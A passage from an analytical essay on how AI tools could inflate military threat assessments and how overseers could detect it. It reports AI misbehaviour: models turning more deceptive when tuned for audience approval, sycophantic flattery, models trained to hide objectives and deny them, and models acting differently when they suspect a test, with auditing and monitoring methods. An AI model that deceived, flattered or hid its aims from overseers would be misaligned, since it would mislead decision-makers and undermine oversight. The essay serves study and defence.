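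Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Of the 21 games, 18 were between different models and three were between copies of the same model. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

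Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model picked any of them, even when losing.

Payne's instructions encouraged some of this. In one scenario, he told the models that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction." In another, allies had warned that they would reconsider their security commitments if the player backed down. A model that attacked after reading these instructions was acting on a threat estimate Payne had supplied, so the game could not show whether the model would have reached the same estimate from raw intelligence.

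The framing of a crisis also strongly affected how far GPT-5.2 escalated. In games without a deadline, the furthest it typically went was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it typically went at least as far as threatening the enemy's cities. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. A buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would still have badly misjudged how it behaves.

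### Forecasts of an opponent's next move

Payne's games also produced something closer to a threat estimate, because each model had to predict its opponent's action before every move. Payne scored every action on a scale that the models could not see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and measured how far the predictions were from the actual moves.

| Model | Average size of error | Average lean | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
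|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 8% |

Gemini tended to overestimate its opponents' aggression and GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate it, while Claude's errors nearly cancelled out. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether models tend to overestimate threats.

Claude's record looks less balanced on closer inspection. If 6 percent of its forecasts were at least 200 points too low, those alone moved its average at least 12 points in the "too low" direction. For the overall average to come out 6 points too high, the other 94 percent must have been too high by at least

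(6 + 12) / 0.94 ≈ 19 points

on average. Claude therefore leaned slightly towards alarm on most turns and missed some of the biggest escalations. An intelligence agency with such a record could claim to be unbiased on average and still fail in the worst crises.

In several games, a model identified warning signs but discounted them. On the final turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes, and a simulated accident then escalated them to full nuclear war.

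Payne built these accidents into the game. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with a more extreme one. No forecaster could have predicted these accidents, and they would make any model seem to underestimate its opponent. The models also faced different opponents. GPT-5.2 often played Claude, which kept going further than it had announced. Gemini often played GPT-5.2, which was restrained unless it had a deadline. Some of each model's apparent bias may therefore come from the opponents it faced.

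The scale also makes the averages hard to interpret. Fifty points separate a border incursion from all-out conventional war, and the same gap separates a final nuclear warning from nuclear war. Gemini's average lean of 55 points could reflect many small exaggerations or a few large ones. A model that overestimates how aggressive a fictional leader will be on the next turn would not necessarily overcount a real country's warheads.

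### A lean towards "yes"

Models may also overestimate the chance that an event will happen. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked twelve models to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament with 925 human participants. The models' average probability was significantly above 50 percent, although the answer to only about half the questions was "yes".

With so few questions, this is only a hint. If each answer were a coin toss, the share of "yes" answers among 31 would typically differ from half by

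0.5 / √31 ≈ 9 percentage points

through luck alone. The models are also several generations old. But the result resembles Jeffrey Friedman's finding that officials were too ready to believe the statements they judged. As with the officials, such a lean would inflate threats overall only if agencies ask about dangers more often than about harmless explanations.

A related fault is to report evidence that isn't there. In the experiment with German soldiers, the AI search returned passages for questions whose correct answer was "none." This fault would do the most harm when an analyst already suspects something and asks the software to look for signs of it.

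### Tuning a model to please people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

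Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), measured how readily eleven models side with users who ask for advice on personal conflicts. The models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers as higher in quality and had more trust in the model that gave them. This preference helps explain why ratings alone will not remove the flattery.

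Changing an answer to suit a user can also make it more accurate. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked three models questions in mathematics and medicine and then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenge in 58 percent of cases, moving to a correct answer in 44 percent of all cases and to a wrong one in 15 percent. An officer who objects to a draft may also know something the model does not.

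Batu El and James Zou studied a situation closer to that of a military service seeking money. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), they trained two small open models to win over an audience simulated by other language models. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and learned from the versions the audience preferred. El and Zou then checked the texts for deception. Their main results follow.

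| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so the last one means disinformation nearly tripled, possibly from a low level.

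This is the closest laboratory parallel to tuning a model for budget approval, because the reward depended on an audience's decision and not on whether the text was true. A military service could do something similar by training a model on the threat reports that accompanied successful budget requests. If legislators approve more money after reading about a larger enemy, the model would produce such reports more often.

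The parallel fails in several places. Congressional committees can have staff, classified briefings and rival agencies that tell them a text is wrong, and the simulated shoppers and voters had none of these. People expect a sales pitch to persuade, but an intelligence report has to follow standards on sources and uncertainty, and reviewers can send it back. Budget decisions are also too rare to train on directly. A service gets one budget a year, while training of this kind needs thousands of judgments. A developer would therefore need officers or software to stand in for Congress, and the model would learn their preferences instead of Congress's.

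El and Zou also measured deceptive statements rather than estimates. A check for false statements might miss a report that inflates a threat by leaving out reassuring evidence. And some audiences prefer to hear that a threat is small, as Westmoreland's command did in 1967.

The experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues did measure estimates, and its models mostly added their assigned bias to the true value. But those models did not learn the bias from people's approval. Together with *Moloch's Bargain*, the experiment makes it plausible that tuning could inflate threat estimates. A direct test would tune copies of one model on different rewards, such as accuracy, officers' ratings and the approval of a mock budget committee, then give all the copies the same intelligence file and compare their estimates. None of the experiments described above did this.

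### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces came close to boarding the ship because of the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

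The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

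The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that the analyst had produced it with AI, and found the chatbot's mistake. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war."

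Later accounts disagree about the analyst's role. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that the analyst discovered AI had generated the report. CNN's text, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), contradicts this, saying that officials "dug deeper into the report put together by a special operations command analyst." The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, but the article itself blames the chatbot, as CNN does.

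CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system, though a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. The account depends entirely on anonymous sources because the Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about the report.

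On the available evidence, this was a false alarm rather than threat inflation, because nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone stood to gain from the error. No one has reported that the analyst wanted the ship to be carrying weapons parts, or that the command was seeking money for a mission against such ships.

The case is also weak evidence that the chatbot leaned towards alarm, because an error in the other direction would probably have gone unnoticed. If the chatbot had described real weapons parts as farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off and no official would have gone back to the manifest. Weapons parts are also rare in ships' cargoes, so even an unbiased tool that searched for them could raise mostly false alarms, like the software that looks for hidden launchers.

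The second use of AI may have been as harmful as the first. Schuler notes that the standard format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report. An officer who saw it as a chatbot's answer might have asked where it came from. Schuler also cites CNN's finding that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking what the systems produce.

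Officials caught the mistake because someone was about to act on it and the underlying intelligence was still available to check. If the same chatbot had misread a document about a Chinese missile factory, there would have been no planned boarding to prompt a second check.

### Israel's disputed target list

A model's output can also change because its users want more of it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the Lavender system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

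The number depended on the score at which the army treated someone as a militant, and by these accounts the army changed that threshold. One officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that superiors kept demanding more targets. Another source told Abraham that developers had also trained the system on data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

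The Israeli army denied this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records.

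If the officers are right, the pressure came from commanders, and the software itself did not have to be biased. Lowering the threshold could change the army's description of a person from civilian to militant while that person's score stayed the same. This would be threat inflation only if the army reported the new targets as militants with the same confidence as the rest.

The officers said the army had approved the system after checking several hundred of its selections by hand and finding about 90 percent correct. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake. But the check applied only to the threshold in use at the time. A lower threshold would add people with lower scores, so the share of mistakes would probably rise, and the army would have to repeat the check to find out by how much.

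## How civilians could detect inflation in AI assessments

According to the officers, the Israeli army tested Lavender by checking several hundred of the people it had marked. Nobody can yet check a forecast of what China will have in 2044 that way, and most civilians may not see the intelligence behind a forecast even for next year. They would have to rely on indirect checks. Some of these require only a way to query the system, while others require secret files or the vendor's training data.

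### Evidence the service does not control

Corona satellites settled the argument over the missile gap by photographing places the Air Force could only speculate about. Anyone can now buy satellite images, though not the sharpest ones. In the summer of 2021, American researchers outside government used them to find two fields of missile silos under construction in western China. The discovery suggested that the Pentagon's 2020 forecast for China's nuclear arsenal was too low, so outside evidence can also show that a military organization did not exaggerate.

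A checker would begin by writing down what should be visible if the assessment were true, such as factories, roads or construction crews. Choosing the places to photograph by lot then avoids looking only where the last alarm came from. Suppose a region has 10,000 sites where a launcher could stand, and an AI system reports launchers at 1,000 of them (invented numbers). The checker buys pictures of 100 random sites and finds no launchers. If the report were right, the chance of that result would be

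0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 38,000.

The same pictures would also make any total above about 300 launchers unlikely, because even if only 3 percent of sites held a launcher, the chance of finding none in 100 sites would be about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰).

This reasoning holds only if a launcher would be visible in a photograph when present. It fails for missiles in tunnels, and it cannot establish how many warheads China has in storage or what its leaders intend. Outside estimates may be less independent than they look, since private experts often start from the Pentagon's published figures. US licensing rules also let the government restrict what American satellite companies photograph or sell when national security is at stake.

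### Keeping score

An overseer could make the system state probabilities for events in the near future, store the answers and compare them with what happens. Suppose it gives a 30 percent chance to each of 50 events, such as a missile test within three months, when the true rate is 15 percent. If the system were calibrated, about 15 of the events would occur. Instead the overseer should expect 7 or 8. The standard error, which is the typical chance variation in the count if 30 percent were right, is

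√(50 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 3.2,

so the expected gap of 7.5 events is 2.3 standard errors. By a common convention, a gap of two or more is unlikely to be luck.

If the system states a probability q and the true rate is p, the expected gap reaches two standard errors after

n = 4q(1 − q) / (q − p)²

forecasts. Luck will make the actual gap smaller than that about half the time, so an overseer who wants to be fairly sure of catching the error needs roughly twice as many. In every row of the table, the system doubles the true danger.

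| Stated probability | True rate | Forecasts for an expected gap of two standard errors | Forecasts for about a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 38 | 85 |
| 10% | 5% | 144 | 310 |
| 2% | 1% | 784 | 1,660 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 17,000 |

A system that makes twenty 2 percent forecasts a year would need 39 years to make the 784 forecasts required to detect that it had doubled the true probability. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can therefore expose exaggeration about missile tests and troop movements, but hardly any about a nuclear attack or an invasion, where doubling a small probability could change policy most.

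These numbers also assume that the events are independent, and events in one country often are not. If 50 forecasts fall into groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they carry only as much information as

50 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 14

independent ones.

The Pentagon's buying policy makes the problem worse. If the armed forces get each new model within 30 days of its release, the old model's track record may end long before it becomes useful. Testing the new model on old questions is risky because its training text may include the answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the same warning about its accuracy scores for several models.

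To learn why a system exaggerates, which a bad score alone does not show, an overseer could compare forecasts on which a budget depends, such as those about the missiles a planned interceptor would face, with forecasts on which nothing depends. If the system overstates both equally, it probably has a general tendency to answer "yes". If it overstates only the first group, the service's interest becomes a more likely cause. Detecting a difference of a given size between the groups takes about twice as many forecasts in each as detecting a bias of that size in a single group. Somebody other than the service or the vendor should choose the questions, because easy ones may hide a poor record on the rest.

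### Changing the customer and keeping the evidence

A counterfactual test can produce a result in an afternoon. The tester must be able to run the system as the service has set it up, with its standing instructions and document library, but does not need to inspect its internal workings.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports the largest published test of this kind. The test used sentences that already contained the answer to a question and changed only the name of the country, politician or company. In one, a government's funding claims don't hold up when partners ask for proof, so the right label is "not credible" whether the government is Sweden's or Algeria's. Across 1.9 billion answers, the 16 models tested favored Western and wealthier countries. Training models to follow instructions reduced the bias, but larger models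 had more of it.

If military models share this preference, they may judge a poor, non-Western adversary more harshly than the evidence warrants. However, the test covered labels such as credibility and breaches of international law, and a model that gets those wrong could still count launchers correctly. The models also rated defense companies harshly, so the results show no sign of a bias toward arms sellers.

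To test for threat inflation, a tester could run each of 100 intelligence files on suspected launchers twice, once as a request from a missile-defense command and once as a request from the State Department. In an example with invented numbers, the system's estimates average 118 launchers for the command and 106 for the State Department. If the difference varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of the average difference is 40/√100 = 4, so the gap of 12 launchers is three standard errors. The tester should also run each file twice for the same customer, to confirm that the gap disappears.

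To test whether a budget request influences the assessment, the tester can add a sentence saying that the service is seeking money for a new interceptor. The effect of changing the country's name is harder to interpret. A forecast for France should differ from one for China even if the two files look alike, because the model has other information about both countries. The tester can avoid this problem by asking only questions that the file answers, such as how many launchers appear in a set of photographs.

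A system that adds 30 launchers to the estimate it gives every customer will pass all these tests. This is a serious gap, because tuning a system on one command's ratings could easily raise its estimates for everyone.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. By that measure, Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of the real conversations Anthropic examined. Testers can reduce this risk by changing one detail in real requests and replaying them, rather than inventing files.

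### Forecasts that contradict each other

An overseer cannot yet score a forecast for 2040, but can check whether it is consistent with the system's other forecasts. The *Negation* check in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. Suppose a system gives a 60 percent chance that China will have more than 1,500 warheads in 2040 and, in a separate session, a 55 percent chance that it will have 1,500 or fewer. These add up to 115 percent, so at least one answer is too high. The officials in Jeffrey Friedman's survey also gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent.

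Andrews and Sarkar combine many such rules into one number by treating a model's probabilities as prices for bets. In one case, a model gave a 40.00 percent chance that a stock's return would fall in a certain range, 38.33 percent for the range above it, and 81.67 percent for the two ranges together. A bettor could buy one-dollar bets on the two separate ranges for a total of 78.33 cents, sell a one-dollar bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.34 cents whatever happened. That is about 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three bets. Forecasts are coherent if no set of bets guarantees a profit.

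Andrews and Sarkar also added notes that should not have affected the forecast. Most of these notes made the model they studied most closely contradict itself more, about ten times as much in the worst cases. In one of the two most harmful notes, the requester admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. Even mentioning a phone battery at 70 percent had an effect. A general's offhand opinion in a request might have the same effect on a threat assessment, and an overseer could test for this without knowing anything about the threat.

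The method needs far less data than scorekeeping. Andrews and Sarkar compared all 105 pairs of models and found a statistically clear difference in coherence for 101 pairs, but in accuracy for only 32. They could also apply the method to predictions of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, where they found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 percent of the stake.

But a coherent forecast can still be badly inflated. A system that always gives a 90 percent chance of more than 1,500 warheads and a 10 percent chance of 1,500 or fewer will pass a coherence test, even if the true chance of more than 1,500 is 20 percent. Models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate, so a poor result is a reason to look further, but a good result is less informative, partly because it depends so much on how the questions are presented. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions about a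 stock in one request, the contradictions almost vanished. A vendor could make its system more consistent without making it more accurate by having it answer related questions together. Testers should also compare answers given to different users on different days.

### A second model trained by someone else

An overseer can give the same file to a second model and, if the estimates differ, ask why. The second model must be on the same classified network, which has become easier to arrange since the Pentagon allowed more vendors onto its classified networks.

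Which second model is best depends on what the overseer is looking for. Suppose each model makes random errors with a standard deviation of 20 launchers, and military tuning makes the first one add another 20. If the errors of the two models have a correlation of ρ, the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of

20√(2(1 − ρ)).

A copy of the same model without the military tuning will share most of the tuned model's random errors. If the correlation between the two models' errors (ρ) is 0.8, the standard deviation of the gap between their assessments is about 13, and the expected gap reaches two standard errors after two files. If the second model is unrelated and ρ is 0, the standard deviation is 28 and the overseer needs eight files. The untuned copy is therefore better for finding out what the military tuning did.

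However, the comparison cannot detect errors that both models learned from the same texts. If both learned from old threat assessments to add 30 launchers, their estimates will still agree. An unrelated model might reveal the error, but such models are hard to find, because even one built abroad or by a rival company has probably been trained on much of the same internet text. Elbouanani and colleagues tested models from the United States, China, France and Canada, and still found consistent preferences for the West, which persisted when the models were questioned in Chinese or Russian.

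Disagreement between models also doesn't show which one is right. An overseer who assumes the lower estimate is correct will miss threats when the higher one is accurate. It is better to use disagreements to choose which files a human expert should read.

### Tracing claims to their sources

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines "probably", also requires analysts to be objective, keep political considerations out of their judgments and describe their sources. The intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing have asked how anyone could verify that a language model meets these requirements. Their Air University proposal, *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, points out that models can invent sources and give different answers to identical requests, but it does not yet offer a test.

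Reviewers could start by choosing claims from a report at random, opening the source cited for each one, and judging whether it supports the claim with the stated degree of confidence. If 5 percent of the claims lack support, a random sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Because the model may answer differently next time, the agency must save the exact draft, the model's version number and the documents the search tool supplied.

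To check an AI assessment, reviewers need security clearances and access to the original reports. They have to trace each claim back to the original evidence, because a citation to an earlier AI draft only shows that the system has made the claim before. This check should catch an invented source, a "could" that has become a "will", and five citations that all lead back to one informant, as happened with Iraq. It would also have caught the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo before any aircraft took off.

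Civilians can also test whether a model invents answers by asking it trick questions like those the German soldiers were asked. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models made up answers about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Checking a report's citations won't reveal whether it left out reassuring evidence. To detect such omissions, reviewers could give the AI system a file with equal numbers of alarming and reassuring documents, all equally reliable, and count how many of each it cites. If it cites 80 percent of the alarming documents and 45 percent of the reassuring ones, the report as a whole will overstate the threat.

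### Looking for hidden aims

AI researchers have practiced finding aims that a model conceals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek the approval of the software that scored it and to hide that aim. A drafting tool that writes whatever its raters like has a similar aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data.

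Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by training 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and to deny it when asked. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another language model then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the investigator could only chat with its target, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which had the target continue many pieces of raw text, raised this to 58 percent. On the models hardest to audit, success averaged 22 percent across all the tools. Tools that examine a model's internals did worse overall than the best tools that use only its output.

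One group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, which resembles a military system that gives a particular command the assessments it wants. The investigator rarely noticed this behavior by chatting with the models. With a tool that makes a model write the user's next message, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The imaginary users claimed to work for Anthropic, so the investigator knew which group to test. If a vendor had tuned a military model on requests from missile-defense officers, an auditor might find traces of those requests in the same way.

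These success rates overstate what an inspector could achieve. The researchers knew each hidden behavior and counted an attempt as a success if any of the ten guesses matched it. An inspector would not know which of the ten guesses, if any, was right. However, the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may do better.

Anthropic's tool for reading a model's internal activity uses two more copies of the model. One turns the numbers inside the original into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text. The two copies are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. Auditors tried the tool on the model from the Marks experiment without seeing the model's training data. They identified the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent without the tool.

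The tool can also show what a model assumes about its user. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's output suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers were still in a foreign language. An auditor might hope for a similar clue if a model raised its estimates because it assumed the reader was an officer who wanted a large number.

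The explanations contain invented details, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they usually get the general theme right. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 3 statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) reports that the company already runs monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The alternative, reading a model's answers and written reasoning, may be becoming less effective. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

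Even a perfect audit for hidden aims would miss much of the inflation described so far. A model trained on old estimates that exaggerated how quickly adversaries modernize can repeat that error without any hidden aim. Comparing the model's estimates with the evidence would be more useful.

### Who could run the checks

Hardly any civilian has access to everything these methods need. The table shows who could plausibly carry out each one in the United States.

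| Check | What the checker needs | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | commercial images, published records | researchers, journalists, committee staff |
| Scorekeeping | every forecast, with its date | inspectors general, reviewers under the Director of National Intelligence |
| Changed facts and consistency | use of the system as the service runs it | Pentagon civilians, cleared committee staff |
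| Second model | the same files on a classified network | another intelligence agency |
| Source tracing | the original intelligence | inspectors general, reviewers under the Director of National Intelligence |
| Hidden aims | the model's internals, ideally its training data | the vendor, or cleared specialists it admits |

The most relevant US law is the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to check that finished intelligence is objective and independent of political considerations, and to report the findings to Congress. The requirement covers finished reports, so it applies whether a person or a model drafted them. However, the reviewers work for the Director, who fired the two heads of the National Intelligence Council in 2025.

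Congress is more independent. Its intelligence committees must by law be kept informed of intelligence activities, and legislators can withhold money from a system until its owner allows a test, but they have few staff with the technical skills to run one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has many more such staff, but a 2011 directive generally denies it access to the agencies' analyses and analytical techniques. Congress could change that restriction by statute.

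Inspectors general can demand an agency's records, including its logs of AI use. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, but must explain the decision to Congress. A president can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025 when he fired the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

The successor to Enthoven's office reviews the costs and merits of weapons programs for the Pentagon. It could run counterfactual tests on the threat estimates it receives, as Enthoven's analysts made their own counts of Soviet soldiers. The Pentagon also has an independent office for testing weapons, but Defense Secretary Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

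The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to have a team develop a common way of assessing AI models, which could include tests for inflated estimates. Rules the Pentagon writes for itself offer less protection than a statute. Kane and Chaudhry report that the January strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not in a statute. Legislators who want a check to stay in force when the Pentagon is in a hurry to deploy AI would have to write it into law.

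### Contracts and secrecy

A vendor can refuse to show an inspector its training data, and the government may have no right to see it unless the contract grants one. The January strategy's demand for "any lawful use" covers what the Pentagon may do with a model, not what the vendor must disclose. Before signing, a buyer could require the vendor to keep a working copy of each version of the model, hand over the instructions it gave to raters, disclose any extra weight given to missed threats so that users can undo it, and give access to outside testers with security clearances. Once the contract is signed, the vendor has less reason to agree to these terms, especially if the military service already depends on its software.

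For most of the checks, the inspector only has to use the system where it already runs. The audits for hidden aims are the main exception, and the vendor could host those on its own premises. These arrangements would help address vendors' fair concern that inspections could expose their valuable training methods or give spies another copy of the model to steal.

When an agency keeps its forecasts secret, the public cannot verify the score it calculates from them. The agency could publish a digital fingerprint of each forecast on the day it is made. A standard formula computes this short string of characters from the file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same string. When the agency releases the file years later, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the file has not changed. The agency should add random text to the file before computing the string,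 because outsiders could otherwise guess a short forecast and check whether it produces the same string.

That would prove when the service made a forecast, but the service could still register ten forecasts and reveal only the best. An inspector would have to number every forecast and make sure that none disappears. The agencies might also keep the files secret for decades, so cleared staff would have to publish a summary sooner, perhaps showing only how often events given a 30 percent chance happened.

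### When the overseer prefers the alarming answer

All these methods depend on the people who run them wanting an accurate answer. A senator whose state builds the interceptor may not want one, and a defense secretary who has publicly described a threat, as Laird had in 1969, may not either.

Such an overseer can inflate the threat picture without falsifying a test, by choosing which reports get reviewed. Suppose 100 AI assessments contain errors, half too high and half too low (these numbers are also invented), and a careful review corrects 80 percent of the errors in the reports it examines. If the overseer orders reviews only of the calm reports, the reviewers will correct 40 of the 50 underestimates and none of the overestimates. That leaves 50 overestimates and 10 underestimates, even though the reviewers did honest work and the AI system had no bias.

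An overseer can also inflate an estimate by choosing reviewers with known views, as Ford's advisory board did with Team B, or by ordering new tests until one supports the larger number. A president who wants to show that a strike succeeded can just as easily understate what survived, by having officials question every report of surviving equipment and accept every report of damage.

Choosing the reports for review at random would keep overseers from picking their targets. Setting the test and the passing score in advance would make it harder to repeat a test until it gives the desired result. Congress could also let the minority party on a committee order the same checks as the majority, and send the results to both. That would help in a dispute like the one over Safeguard, where senators had opposite reasons to doubt the SS-9 estimate. It would help much less with a weapon built in factories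 across most states, because members of both parties might then prefer the larger threat estimate.
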